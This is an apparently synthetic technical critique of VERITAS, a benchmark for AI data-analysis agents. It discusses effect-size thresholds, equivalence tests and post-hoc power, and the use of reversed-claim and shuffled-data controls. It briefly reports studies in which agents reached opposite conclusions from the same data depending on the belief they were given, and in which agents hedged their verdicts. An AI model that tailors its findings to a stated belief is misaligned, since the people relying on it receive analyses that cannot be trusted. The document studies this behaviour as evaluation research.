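Changing the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) moves only the boundary between "refuted" and "underpowered". The SESOI affects the label only through the power, which matters only when p is 0.05 or more. If a result is significant, its direction determines whether the claim is supported or refuted, and untestable items are invalid whatever the SESOI. A larger SESOI is easier to detect, so the power rises and more non-significant results count as refutations. For the claim about the number of frames in a heart scan, the test has a power of 0.96 to detect a correlation of 0.3 but only 0.69 to detect one of 0.2, so the claim should be labelled "refuted" under the standard profile and "underpowered" under the strict one.

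Nine of the 59 testable claims change label between the strict and loose profiles. Stoffl and colleagues conclude that sensitivity to the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) is limited, which is true of the totals. But the number of supported claims stays at 32 because of how the rule is defined, and it would stay constant for any bank of claims, so it is not evidence that the supported effects are large enough to matter.

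For example, the claim that age correlates with tumour volume in grade 4 tumours is tested on 396 patients, with a SESOI of 0.3. A correlation of 0.1 in that sample would be just significant, with a 95% confidence interval from about 0 to 0.2. The claim would be labelled "supported" even though the whole interval lies below the SESOI. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes a minimum-effect test, which tests whether an effect exceeds the SESOI. If the rule required a claim to pass this test to be labelled "supported", the labels in the first column would change as well.

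The choice of profile can also change a claim's label. All 18 heart claims that use a single measurement from the scans have the loose profile, with a SESOI of 0.8. Under the standard profile, their power would fall from 0.86 to 0.48, and a non-significant claim such as cardiac_19 would be labelled underpowered instead of refuted.

A difference of 0.8 is probably not the smallest difference in heart volume that a cardiologist would care about. Stoffl and colleagues use the loose profile for claims where they expect a large effect, which is not the same as the smallest effect of interest. They say that thresholds may need adjusting to the field. Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, give an example of how to derive a threshold from the subject matter. Suppose a drug weakens a muscle, and earlier work suggests that the muscle's pH would have to fall by about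 0.3 to explain the loss of force. A researcher could then set the threshold at 0.1, and a smaller change would count against acidity as the explanation.

Sixty-four claims about hearts and tumours would need a lot of such reasoning. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) accepts the conventional small, medium and large effects as a starting point when nothing better is available, so the three profiles are defensible as a first version. They are least defensible where a claim's label changes with the profile the evaluator picks.

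### Comparison with equivalence testing

Stoffl and colleagues trace their labels to a 2018 tutorial by Lakens, Scheel and Isager on equivalence testing, a way of showing that an effect is too small to matter. However, the rule uses a power calculation instead of an equivalence test, and the two can give different results.

Where an ordinary test assumes no effect, an equivalence test starts from the assumption that the effect is at least as large as the SESOI. In the usual version, two one-sided tests (TOST), the analyst tests the difference against the SESOI in each direction:

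t_L = (difference + SESOI) / standard error

t_U = (difference − SESOI) / standard error

If t_L is significantly above zero and t_U significantly below it, the data rule out effects as large as the SESOI in either direction. With each test at the 0.05 level, this is equivalent to checking whether the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −SESOI and +SESOI. The interval is 90% because each one-sided test leaves 5% in one tail.

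Consider again the claim that night workers have a faster resting pulse than day workers. This time there are 64 people in each group, the standard deviation is still 10 beats, and the smallest difference of interest is 5 beats (d = 0.5). Suppose the night workers' pulse is 3.4 beats faster, a d of 0.34.

The standard error is 1.77 beats, so t is 1.92 and p is about 0.06. The power to detect a difference of 5 beats is 0.80. Because the result is non-significant and the power is high enough, the label is "refuted". Yet a difference of 5 beats is well inside the 95% confidence interval, which runs from about 0 to 6.9 beats (a d of about 0 to 0.69). The equivalence test also fails to show that the difference is less than 5 beats. For the upper limit, t_U is (3.4 − 5) / 1.77 = −0.90, with a one-sided p-value of about 0.18, and the 90% interval reaches 6.3 beats.

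The claim is only about a faster pulse, so a slower one needn't be ruled out, and the upper test would be enough by itself. Lakens allows this one-sided version, but it doesn't help here because the upper test is the one that fails.

The observed difference of 3.4 beats is closer to 5 than to zero, so the data fit a difference of 5 beats better than no difference. A two-sided test against a true difference of 5 gives a p-value of about 0.37, compared with 0.06 for no difference. Greenland and colleagues list as a common misinterpretation the idea that a non-significant result from a high-powered test supports no difference over the alternative. They point out that the p-value for no difference can lie between 0.05 and 0.10, with a power of 0.90 against some alternative, while the p-value for that alternative is above 0.10. A reasonable analyst would call the pulse result unsettled, perhaps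 leaning towards the claim.

Lakens combines the ordinary test with the equivalence test, which gives four possible outcomes. The VERITAS rule matches them only in part.

| Different from zero? | Smaller than the SESOI? | Interpretation | VERITAS label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Not shown | There is an effect | Supported or refuted, by direction |
| Yes | Yes | There is an effect, but it is too small to matter | Supported or refuted, by direction |
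| Not shown | Yes | Any effect is too small to matter | Refuted, or underpowered if power is below 0.80 |
| Not shown | Not shown | Undetermined | Underpowered, or refuted if power is at least 0.80 |

The pulse example belongs in the last row. With 64 people per group, the rule labels the hypothesis "refuted" if the difference is not significant, which means up to about 3.5 beats. The equivalence test rules out a 5-beat effect only if the observed difference is below about 2.1 beats. For differences between 2.1 and 3.5 beats, the data therefore don't support the label "refuted".

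The rule can also be too cautious. With 60 people and a SESOI of 0.3, the power for a correlation is 0.65, so every non-significant result counts as underpowered. But if the observed correlation were within about 0.09 of zero, the sample would be large enough for an equivalence test to rule out a correlation of 0.3.

This is an old dispute in drug testing, where companies have to show that a generic drug reaches the blood in about the same amount as the original. *A Comparison of the Two One-Sided Tests Procedure and the Power Approach* (Schuirmann, 1987) examined a then-standard method that treated two drugs as equivalent if the difference was non-significant at the 0.05 level and the estimated power was at least 0.80. VERITAS uses the same two conditions to label a non-significant result "refuted".

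Schuirmann found that greater precision can prevent two drugs from being classed as equivalent under this method. In his example, a difference of up to 20 units doesn't matter, and a study finds a difference of 10. The drugs count as equivalent if the standard error is 6 but not if it is 2, even though the smaller error means the difference is known much more precisely, and 10 is still only half the limit. The two one-sided tests avoid this problem because a smaller standard error widens the range of observed differences that count as equivalent.

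The same thing happens in the pulse example if the observed difference stays at 3.4 beats while the groups grow. With 63 people in each group, the power is just under 0.80 and the claim is labelled "underpowered". With 64 to 67, the label is "refuted". With 68, p drops below 0.05 and the label becomes "supported". The claim is therefore labelled "refuted" before it is labelled "supported", even though each added person makes the same difference stronger evidence for it.

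The error rates also differ. If the true effect is exactly the SESOI, the chance of a false "refuted" under the VERITAS rule is one minus the power. That is up to 20% when the power only just meets the required minimum, and 14% for the heart comparisons. An equivalence test at the 0.05 level keeps this error at or below 5%. Greenland and colleagues note that a procedure like the VERITAS rule is biased towards the null hypothesis, because it allows a 5% risk of wrongly rejecting it and a larger risk of wrongly accepting it.

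Equivalence tests don't need many more people than ordinary tests. According to Lakens, an equivalence test needs 70 people per group for an 80% chance of ruling out a medium effect when the true effect is zero, while an ordinary test needs 64 for the same chance of detecting a medium effect. Ruling out a large effect takes 28 people per group, so the heart groups of 30 are big enough for that.

### The objection to calculating power afterwards

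The evaluator calculates power after the analysis, from the number of cases the script used. Hoenig and Heisey (2001) argue in *The Abuse of Power* that power calculations should not be used to interpret a result once it has been obtained. They were responding to advice in 19 journals, two of which required or requested such calculations for non-significant results.

The simplest calculation they criticise is "observed power", which assumes that the true effect equals the observed one. It adds no information to the p-value. In a standard test, a p-value of 0.05 always gives an observed power of about one half, and larger p-values give lower power. A non-significant result therefore essentially cannot have high observed power, and low observed power is only another indication that the result was non-significant.

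Stoffl and colleagues cite this paper and say they designed their calculation to avoid the fallacy. They calculate power from a preset SESOI and the number of cases, not the observed effect. For the pulse study, the power is 0.80 whether the observed difference is 0.1 or 3.4 beats. This is a good answer to the objection about observed power.

But Hoenig and Heisey also reject calculating power for a preset effect that a researcher considers biologically important, and this objection applies directly to VERITAS. The calculation ignores the observed effect, which is the best information about which true effects remain plausible. In the pulse study, an observed difference of 0.1 beats would be good evidence against a true difference of 5 beats, while 3.4 beats is not, but VERITAS would label both results "refuted".

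In one example, a study finds a mean of 2 with a standard error of 1.0255. The result is just short of significance, and the 95% confidence interval runs from −0.01 to 4.01, so the data don't exclude a true mean of 4. The power approach would nevertheless treat a true mean of 4 as very unlikely, because the study had a power of 0.974 to detect it and the result was not significant.

They also describe a paradox in comparing studies. Two pulse studies, one with 40 people per group and one with 64, might both find a difference of 3.4 beats. The smaller study has a p-value of about 0.13 and a power of 0.60, and the larger has a p-value of 0.06 and a power of 0.80. The larger study has more evidence for a difference, but it is the one labelled "refuted". Setting the SESOI in advance does not prevent this.

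The objection casts doubt only on refutations that rest on a non-significant result, especially when the p-value is not far above 0.05. Labels that rest on a significant result are unaffected, including all the supported claims and the typical reversed-direction control. An evaluator can also reasonably use power before the data are collected to choose claims that a sample should be able to settle.

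An evaluator could fix these problems by keeping the four labels and changing one condition. A non-significant result would refute a claim only if the confidence interval excluded effects as large as the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) in the claimed direction; otherwise it would be inconclusive. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* holds that only an equivalence test or a comparable interval method can support a claim that an effect is negligible.

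The present rule is practical because it needs only a p-value, a direction and the group sizes, so it works for almost any test. An interval has to be on the same scale as the SESOI. The reference analyses use rank tests, whose effect sizes are not in standard deviations, so the evaluator would have to restate each SESOI or convert the results. This work is manageable, and Tomek and colleagues provide a free calculator that includes equivalence tests for rank-based comparisons.

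Even with an equivalence test, "refuted" would still depend on the analysis being competent. Lakens notes that showing an effect and showing its absence are not symmetrical, because a badly run experiment can easily make a real effect disappear. A script that assigns patients to the wrong groups at random can do the same. The difference between the groups shrinks towards zero, but the number of patients and therefore the power are unchanged, so the effect is labelled "refuted".

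## True effects and the same effects stated backwards

A positive control, such as the claim that patients with dilated cardiomyopathy have a lower ejection fraction than healthy people, tests every step from choosing the patients to reading the result. A serious mistake at any step tends to weaken or reverse the effect, so a verdict of "supported" is some evidence that the agent made no such mistake.

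How much evidence a control provides depends on the size of its effect. In the run that Stoffl and colleagues describe, the two groups are 42.6 percentage points apart, or about six standard deviations. If the script had swapped the diagnoses of ten patients and ten healthy people, the groups would average about 33% and 47%, judging by the published averages, and the difference would still be significant, with a p-value of about 0.01. An agent could therefore mislabel a third of the people and still pass this control. A control with a smaller effect would reveal that mistake, but then a defensible choice, such as a different statistical test, could also change the label given to the hypothesis.

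### The same numbers with the opposite answer

The reversed-direction control (cardiac_03) replaces "lower" with "higher" in the true claim (cardiac_01), so the same statistics must lead to the opposite answer. In the published run, the 95% confidence interval for the difference was 39.1 to 46.1 points lower in the patients, which supports the true claim and refutes its reversal.

An agent that looks only at the p-value will answer yes to both the true claim and its reverse, and so will one that tends to agree with whatever it is given. The tendency to agree is worth testing for. Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave agents a short paragraph stating a belief, such as one for or against immigration, and told them all to analyse the data rigorously. Agents given opposite beliefs reported opposing conclusions from the same data. A stated belief probably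 influences agents more than a claim to test does. *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) found that suggesting a hypothesis shifted the results of some current models a lot and those of others hardly at all.

A model can score well on true claims and still misjudge nearly all false ones. Aarnes and Setty (2026), in *Towards Robust Numerical Claim Verification*, took true claims containing numbers and altered the numbers to make the claims false, leaving the written evidence unchanged. A small model they trained only on unaltered claims correctly judged 96% of the true claims but 9% of the altered ones. The model was reading text, not analysing data, but an agent has to do the same kind of reading when it compares its statistics with a claim.

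The reversed claim should use "higher" rather than "not lower". *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) tested six models and found them much less accurate on negated prompts than on positive ones, with one model scoring 54.6% on negated prompts and 95.5% on positive ones. An agent that gets "not lower" wrong may simply have misread the sentence. "Not lower" is also a different claim, because it is true if the groups are equal, and an ordinary significance test can't establish that they are equal.

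Neither half of the pair catches an agent that answers from medical knowledge.

### How VERITAS scored

Stoffl and colleagues ran every claim ten times with each version of VERITAS.

| Control | Measure | Open models | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive (37 claims) | Evidence label correct | 58.4% | 64.6% |
| | Verdict correct, among runs with a verdict | 72.0% | 84.0% |
| | Verdict correct, among all runs | 58.4% | 79.2% |
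| Reversed-direction (12 claims) | Evidence label correct | 76.7% | 77.5% |
| | Verdict correct, among runs with a verdict | 80.2% | 58.9% |
| | Verdict correct, among all runs | 70.8% | 55.0% |

The published label and verdict scores are not directly comparable, because a failed run counts as wrong for the evidence label but is left out of the verdict score if it never reached a verdict. The "all runs" figures, calculated from the published percentages and run counts, treat a missing verdict as wrong. On that basis, the open-model version did no better on verdicts than on labels for the positive controls. One of the twelve reversed-direction claims is the misfiled no-effect claim about age and tumour volume, which both versions usually got right.

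Stoffl and colleagues attribute the low label scores on positive controls to the need for code that works from start to finish. The results for individual claims fit this explanation. On the 17 positive controls about hearts, the most common label was correct for 16 with GPT-5.2 and for all 17 with the open models. On the 20 about brain tumours, it was correct for only nine with GPT-5.2 and five with the open models. Most of the wrong labels for brain tumours were "invalid" (nine of 11 with GPT-5.2 and 11 of 15 with the open models). So the low scores are mostly due to scripts that never produced usable statistics, and only occasionally to working analyses that missed the effect.

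Reversed claims also need working code, but their label scores are higher, partly because they are easier on average. All five claims that require a model with several variables are positive controls. The bank contains ten true claims that also appear in reverse. On these matched pairs, the GPT-5.2 version has no advantage on reversals, as its most common label was correct for eight of the true claims and eight of the reversals.

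The matched figures for the open models are six and eight, which suggests a second reason. If a script misses a real effect and the sample is large, the rule labels the result "refuted". That label is wrong for the true claim but right for the reversed one, so a faulty analysis can pass a reversed-direction control.

### Why GPT-5.2 did worse on the reversals

The 58.9% is the odd figure in the table because the GPT-5.2 version produced the right label on 77.5% of the reversed-direction runs. Its agents often had statistics that refuted the claim but still didn't answer "no". Stoffl and colleagues report that it answered "inconclusive" more often than the open-model version did.

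The gap of 21 points between the versions comes largely from three reversed claims. On these, the GPT-5.2 version's most common label was "refuted" but its most common verdict was inconclusive, while the open models usually answered no. One is the ejection-fraction claim. The other two say that patients with an abnormal right ventricle have a higher right ejection fraction than healthy people, and that they have a smaller right ventricle. Both versions were inconclusive on a fourth reversal, about dead tissue in brain tumours, where neither usually obtained the right statistics.

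Neither version's most common verdict was yes for any reversed claim. These controls are good at catching a tendency to agree, but that tendency was not the main problem here.

Hedging explains the GPT-5.2 version's weak verdicts on the heart claims much better than incomplete runs do. Stoffl and colleagues blame incomplete runs for its 78.9% verdict accuracy and say that completed runs were highly accurate, but their own figures rule this out. The 78.9% already leaves out the failed runs, and counting those as wrong lowers it only to 77.2%. The percentages imply that about 60 of 284 completed runs gave a wrong verdict and that only six runs failed to give one. Inconclusive was the most common verdict on five heart claims whose answer was yes or no (the three reversals and two claims about hypertrophic hearts), and these five could account for up to 50 of the 60 errors.

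The reason the agents hedged is less clear. An ordinary test of the difference in ejection fraction is highly significant, so under their instructions the verdict should have been no. But all three reversals compare two groups of 30 people, and the planning stage includes a warning that such a comparison is underpowered. The agents may have applied this warning even though it matters only when the result is non-significant.

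The agents may instead have used a one-sided test, which looks for a difference only in the claimed direction. If the claimed direction is "higher" and the values are much lower, the test gives a p-value close to 1, which counts as non-significant. Because the agents and the evaluator calculate power differently, the verdict would then be "inconclusive" and the label "refuted", as with cardiac_19. This would produce exactly the published pattern, but Stoffl and colleagues don't say which tests the agents used in these runs.

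GPT-5.2 does not seem generally prone to hedging. When it worked alone under the same instructions for each stage, 96.9% of its verdicts on the heart claims were correct. Something in the team arrangement caused the hedging, possibly the discussions, in which the smaller GPT-5 Mini also took part.

### Scoring the two halves together

An evaluator can avoid rewarding an agent for favouring one answer by counting a pair as correct only if the agent answers yes to the true claim and no to its reversal. An agent that always answers yes scores 50% when the claims are scored separately, but zero when they are scored in pairs.

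The share of pairs that an agent gets entirely right has to be measured directly, because it can't be calculated from separate scores on the claims and their reversals. In *Competence-Based Evaluation of Logical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Jiang and Zhai (2026) gave models puzzles about who stands in front of whom, each in two equivalent wordings. On puzzles with 1,024 people, GPT-4.1 was right on 77.5% of the original wordings but got both wordings right in only 56.8% of the pairs. If A and B are the accuracies on the two halves, the share of pairs with both halves right can be anything from A + B − 1 (or zero, if that is negative) to the smaller of A and B. With 80% on each half, it can be anything from 60% to 80%. The same arithmetic applies to a claim and its reversal, even though they have opposite answers and the two wordings of a puzzle have the same one.

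The combination of answers also helps to locate the fault.

| True claim | Reversed claim | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | No | None |
| Yes | Yes | The agent ignores the direction or agrees with any claim |
| No | No | The analysis lost the effect, or the agent rejects everything |
| No | Yes | The agent swapped the groups or misread a sign |

Stoffl and colleagues didn't score their claims in pairs, but the ten that match can be scored that way from their results. The table gives the most common verdicts for each version, with the true claim before its reversal.

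| True claim | GPT-5.2 | Open models |
|---|---|---|
| Dilated hearts have a lower ejection fraction | Yes, inconclusive | Yes, no |
| Dilated hearts have a larger left ventricle when full | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Dilated hearts have a larger left ventricle when emptied | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Hypertrophic hearts have more muscle | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Abnormal right ventricles have a lower ejection fraction | Yes, inconclusive | Yes, no |
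| Abnormal right ventricles are larger when full | Yes, inconclusive | Yes, no |
| Patients live longer if surgeons remove the whole visible tumour | Yes, no | No, no |
| Grade 4 tumours have more enhancing tissue than grade 2 | Yes, no | Yes, no |
| Tumours without an IDH mutation have more dead tissue | No, inconclusive | No, inconclusive |
| More enhancing tissue goes with shorter survival | Yes, no | No, no |

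The GPT-5.2 version gets six of the ten pairs right and the open models seven. For evidence labels, the GPT-5.2 version gets eight right and the open models six. Ten pairs are too few to rank the versions, but they reveal errors that single scores hide. On the surgery pair, the open models answered no to both claims, and their most common label for each was "refuted". They usually failed to find the survival advantage, and the same failure earned them a correct mark on the reversed claim.

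An agent that answers yes to both a claim and its reversal has made an error, because the two can't both be true. An evaluator can therefore submit an unsettled claim in both directions and catch some errors without an answer key. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) uses the same logic on pairs of statements of which exactly one is true. Two no answers prove nothing by themselves, because a claim and its reversal are both false if there is no difference.

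### A strong effect that disappeared

The clearest failure on a positive control was on the claim that brain tumours without an IDH mutation have more enhancing tissue than tumours with one (glioma_02). The reference analysis gives a p-value of about 10⁻²⁸. Stoffl and colleagues examined five runs of the GPT-5.2 version on this claim, and all five failed.

In one run the analysis was statistically valid, but the results file listed two predictors where the plan had named one predictor and one adjustment variable. An automatic format check rejected the file. The agent tried six times, and the run ended without a verdict.

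The agents in the other four runs finished and answered no. During planning, they had identified tumour grade as a possible confounder, a variable that influences both of the things under study and so creates a misleading link between them. They therefore chose a regression that predicts the logarithm of the enhancing volume (plus one millilitre) from IDH status and grade together. The IDH coefficient, which compares tumours of the same grade but different IDH status, was −0.137 (95% confidence interval −0.643 to 0.368), and the agents concluded that there was no significant association.

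Stoffl and colleagues argue that grade is a mediator here, a step on the path from cause to effect, and that adjusting for it removes the part of the effect that passes through it. Similarly, a study of whether smokers die younger would miss the deaths smoking causes through lung damage if it compared only smokers and non-smokers with equally healthy lungs.

The adjusted comparison is also much less precise than expected for a dataset of this size. Only 10 grade 2 tumours lack the IDH mutation and only about 28 grade 4 tumours have it, so few tumours can be compared with others of the same grade but opposite IDH status. The confidence interval, converted back from logarithms, runs from about half to 1.4 times as much enhancing volume in one type as in the other. That range is too wide to justify a flat no, even to the adjusted question.

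The workflow then made the mistake hard to undo. The statistician's planning instructions are to consider controlling for confounders when a correlation or regression mixes several kinds of patient. Once a plan requires an adjustment, a critic agent checks that the script carries it out, so it would have objected to a script that made the simple, correct comparison. In a separate experiment with the open models, the critic also took part in planning and interpretation. It argued for adjusted tests over simple comparisons, among other unhelpful interventions, and label accuracy fell by 10.2 percentage points.

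Only the true version of the claim can reveal that the agents missed the effect. The bank has no reversed version, but the same adjusted regression would have led the agents to correctly answer no to it.

Over the ten runs in the main results, the GPT-5.2 version's most common label for this claim was "invalid", so technical failures were probably at least as frequent as the wrong adjustment. Fixing the format check would not correct the reasoning error. Stoffl and colleagues suggest having the agents draw a causal diagram before they choose adjustment variables. Evaluators can also test this skill separately. *Ice Cream Doesn't Cause Drowning* (2025) grades language models on whether they identify confounders and mediators.

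### One easy and one hard claim, a hundred times each

Ten runs per claim give only a rough idea of how consistent an agent is, so Stoffl and colleagues ran two positive controls 100 times each with the open models. The easy one was the ejection-fraction claim. The hard one (glioma_25) was the claim that patients with grade 4 tumours live longer if the tumour's MGMT gene is methylated, after adjusting for age and extent of surgery.

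| | Ejection fraction | MGMT and survival |
|---|---|---|
| Successful runs | 95 | 68 |
| Verdict correct, among runs with a verdict | 100% | 37.7% |
| Evidence label correct | 95% | 20% |
| Runs with the most common verdict | 95 (yes) | 26 (yes) |
| Median p-value | 7 × 10⁻²⁹ | 0.050 |
| Median running time | 3.6 minutes | 7.0 minutes |

Every successful run labelled the easy claim correctly, although the agents apparently did not always use the same test. At least a quarter of these runs had a p-value of about 3 × 10⁻¹¹ or higher, which is roughly what a Mann–Whitney test gives for two groups of 30 that don't overlap. The median p-value was smaller and matches the t-test in the published run. The groups are so far apart that both tests lead to the same label.

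On the hard claim, only 26 of the 100 runs returned a verdict of yes, but yes was still the most common verdict, so a majority vote counts it as a success. The main results for VERITAS include accuracies based on majority votes over ten runs, and this example shows that the winning verdict can come from a small share of runs. A researcher who runs the agent once has about a one in four chance of getting a yes.

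Some of the inconsistency comes from the claim itself. In a successful run with GPT-5.2, the p-value was 0.023, close enough to 0.05 that small differences in how a script handles missing values or codes the extent of surgery could push it above that threshold. In the open-model runs, the middle half of the p-values ranged from 0.034 to 0.70. The upper end of that range is too far from 0.023 for such details to explain, and Stoffl and colleagues point to errors in selecting the patients, specifying the model and encoding the survival data.

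The two claims come from opposite ends of the range of difficulty, so they don't show how consistent the agents are on the many claims in between.

### Getting the direction right

The effect size in the hard case is a hazard ratio, the death rate in one group divided by the rate in the other. The GPT-5.2 run found 0.71, which means that patients with methylated tumours died at a rate about 29% lower than the other patients. If a script makes the methylated group the reference instead, the same data give 1 / 0.71, or about 1.40. Someone who expects the first convention will read 1.40 as a higher death rate with methylation. Across the open-model runs, the middle half of the effect sizes ranged from 0.71 to 1.24, and reversed coding may explain some of the values above 1.

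Comparisons between groups have the same weakness. Under the VERITAS instructions, a positive effect means higher values in the first group, so the effect for ejection fraction is −6.15 if the script lists the patients first and +6.15 if it lists the healthy people first. Rank tests add another ambiguity. The Mann–Whitney test compares every patient with every healthy person, 900 pairs here, and counts how often one group has the higher value. If no patient has a higher ejection fraction than any healthy person, the count is 0 or 900, depending on which group the software counts for. The usual effect size rescales this count to between −1 and +1, and formulas differ in which group they give the minus sign. A reader therefore can't tell from the sign alone which group had the higher values.

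Stoffl and colleagues instead use the group means, which can be read only one way as long as each mean is labelled with the right group. The agents have the same instruction when they discuss their verdict.

This check has limits. A rank test doesn't compare means, and tumour volumes are often very uneven, so a few huge tumours could give one group the higher mean even though most of its tumours are smaller. Comparing medians as well would reveal such cases. For correlations, the evaluator can safely use the sign of the effect size, because swapping the two variables doesn't change it. But the evaluator also uses the sign to determine the direction of survival results, so it could label a sound analysis "refuted" if the coding is reversed. Requiring each script to report survival for each named group would prevent this.

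The pairs also help detect an agent that consistently misreads the direction of an effect, because it would answer no to the true claim and yes to its reversal. Neither version gave this combination as its most common verdicts on any of the ten pairs.

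## Claims with nothing behind them: nonsense hypotheses and shuffled data

An evaluator can build a no-effect control by keeping the real data and inventing a claim with no plausible basis, such as a link between the number of frames in a heart scan and the patient's weight. Alternatively, the evaluator can keep an ordinary claim and remove the relationship from the data.

Nonsense hypotheses and shuffled data catch different mistakes. An agent can reject a nonsense claim without analysing the data, because the claim sounds unlikely. Shuffling the data removes the relationship behind an ordinary claim but leaves the claim sounding just as plausible, so this test also catches agents that answer from prior belief.

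### Nonsense claims on real data

The four no-effect and nonsense claims in the VERITAS bank are among nine that need only the patient records. Stoffl and colleagues report that the evidence label on those nine was correct in 90.0% of runs with GPT-5.2 and 54.4% with the open models. With ten runs per claim, the GPT-5.2 version made at most nine errors on the four claims, so it was right in at least 31 of those 40 runs. The same calculation gives no minimum for the open models, because they made 41 errors on the nine claims and could have been wrong in all 40 runs. Some of the errors may not be false positives, since a crashed script also counts as wrong.

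With only four claims, an agent that tossed a coin between "supported" and "refuted" would get all of them right about one time in 16. Running each claim ten times doesn't help much, because every run uses the same patients. If those patients' data contain a chance correlation, a sound agent will find it all ten times. A faulty script can also pass a no-effect control, just as it can pass a reversed-direction one.

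More data would create another problem, because the correlation between two real variables is rarely exactly zero. With 150 hearts, a correlation has to reach about 0.16 to be significant, so a tiny association between the number of frames and weight would usually go unnoticed. With 100,000 hearts, 0.006 would be enough. Such an association could easily exist, because a slower heartbeat produces more frames if the scanner records them at fixed intervals, and heart rate may vary a little with weight. An agent that answered yes would be right about the data, but the evaluator would count a false positive. The VERITAS rule would not prevent this, since it ignores the smallest effect size of interest (SESOI) once a result is significant.

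Generating many nonsense hypotheses helps with both problems. *When AI Does Science* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2025) did this to check three hypotheses from KOSMOS, an AI system that searches the literature, analyses data and proposes findings. One hypothesis was that a score based on the activity of 12 genes predicts whether prostate cancer returns after radiotherapy. The paper compared this score with scores based on randomly chosen genes in the same data. The activity of many genes rises and falls together, so a random set can also predict an outcome, and the proposed genes are only interesting if they predict it better than random sets do.

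The 12-gene score had some predictive value, but so did some random scores. The result for a hypothesis about DNA-repair genes was indistinguishable from the results for random five-gene scores. One gene, CDO1, did stand out from random genes in predicting how breast-cancer cells respond to radiation. Comparing against random genes is stricter than testing against zero, because the random genes share any background association in the data. But it checks findings the agent has already reported, so it doesn't measure how often the agent accepts a false claim.

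### Ways of removing the signal

An evaluator who removes a relationship from the data knows that it is absent, however large the sample. Methods for removing it differ in how much else they remove.

| Method | What stays intact | Drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Shuffle every column separately | The values and name of each variable | Background variables lose their links to each other too |
| Permute the treatment among participants | All links among the other variables | Suits studies that assigned the treatment at random |
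| Invent a treatment and assign it at random | All the original data | The agent needs a made-up description of the treatment |
| Replace the outcome with random numbers | All links among the predictors | The new outcome may look unrealistic |
| Simulate the whole dataset | Only what the evaluator builds in | The data may be too tidy |

Column shuffling is the simplest method and the most destructive. In a survey about marriage, it can produce a 22-year-old who has been married for 15 years. It also removes all confounding. If older patients get a certain drug more often and die sooner, an agent that forgets to adjust for age will wrongly blame the drug in the real data. The same agent will pass the test on the shuffled data, because the drug is no longer linked to age. To catch this mistake, an evaluator has to keep the links with age and remove only the drug's own effect, for instance by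 shuffling only the residuals, as in *LLM GerryMandering*.

Permuting the treatment suits a randomised trial better, because the treatment already had no systematic link to the background variables. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, used this method on two published trials, one of a workplace wellness programme and one of financial information for mothers. For a third study, a consumer survey, they added a column for an information module that nobody had received.

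The documentation has to match the altered data. In early experiments, Gunsilius and colleagues gave agents a small sample with a description of the full dataset, and the agents spent part of the analysis trying to explain the discrepancy. The researchers therefore updated every number in the description. For the three published studies, they also renamed the variables and changed the years so that agents would not recognise the data. A search of 24,542 session logs found no mention of the original studies.

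Random outcomes can also look odd because of the values they take. One experiment in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* replaced each outcome with normally distributed numbers with the same mean and spread. That formula turns a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a bank approved a mortgage, into a decimal that can be negative. A careful agent might become suspicious of such values, and its "no" would then be weak evidence of how it treats ordinary data.

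### Comparing answers on real and shuffled data

The main experiment in *Sanity Checks for Agentic Data Science* compares an agent's answers on real data with its answers on shuffled data. The researchers used 11 datasets from BLADE, a benchmark that pairs data from published studies with research questions. They ran GPT-5.2-Codex, a coding agent from OpenAI, 100 times on each real dataset and 100 times on versions of it with every column shuffled separately. In every run, the agent wrote its own analysis and gave an answer from 0 (a strong no) to 100 (a strong yes).

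Each run also included one of five changes that shouldn't affect a good analyst, and each change was used in 20 of the 100 runs. The researchers added irrelevant variables, replaced the variable names with generic ones, swapped the names around, said before the question that the answer was yes, or said that it was no. The type of change explained less than 6% of the variation in the answers on any real dataset.

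They then applied two checks. The Yes check tested whether the average answer on the real data was reliably above 50. They drew 100 answers at random from the 100 they had, allowing repeats, and took the average. They did this 10,000 times. The share of averages at or below 50 served as a p-value, and the dataset passed if that share was below 0.05.

The Overlap check measures how similar the answers on real data are to the answers on shuffled data. The researchers fit a smooth curve to each set of answers and calculate the area that the two curves share:

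OVL = ∫ min(f_real(x), f_null(x)) dx

Here f_real and f_null are the heights of the curves at answer x. An overlap of 0 means the two sets of answers are completely separate, and 1 means they are identical. Suppose 60% of the answers on shuffled data are low, 30% are in the middle and 10% are high, while on real data 10% are low, 30% are in the middle and 60% are high. The overlap is then 0.1 + 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.5. A dataset passes if the overlap is below 0.2.

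| Question | Average answer, shuffled data | Average answer, real data | Overlap | Checks passed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does an instructor's beauty affect student ratings? | 7.2 | 69.9 | 0.000 | Both |
| Do humans lose more teeth than other primates? | 26.5 | 93.9 | 0.019 | Both |
| Do referees give more red cards to players with darker skin? | 23.2 | 64.3 | 0.052 | Both |
| Do age, sex and help affect how efficiently chimpanzees crack nuts? | 30.4 | 70.0 | 0.069 | Both |
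| Does gender affect mortgage approval? | 29.8 | 53.5 | 0.102 | Both |
| Do schools with fewer students per teacher perform better? | 17.3 | 55.8 | 0.280 | Yes check only |
| Do group size and location affect which monkeys win a contest? | 24.5 | 29.9 | 0.540 | Neither |
| Do people take fewer precautions against hurricanes with feminine names? | 21.1 | 27.6 | 0.549 | Neither |
| Does a simplified page layout help people with dyslexia read faster? | 24.6 | 21.4 | 0.681 | Neither |
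| Do people with children have fewer affairs? | 30.5 | 20.5 | 0.746 | Neither |
| Does children's reliance on others vary with culture and age? | 31.9 | 34.5 | 0.842 | Neither |

Five datasets pass both checks and five fail both. The agent usually answered no on the five that fail, so failing both checks doesn't mean it made a mistake. Relying on a single run is risky, because the agent answered yes in at least one run on the real data for all 11 datasets.

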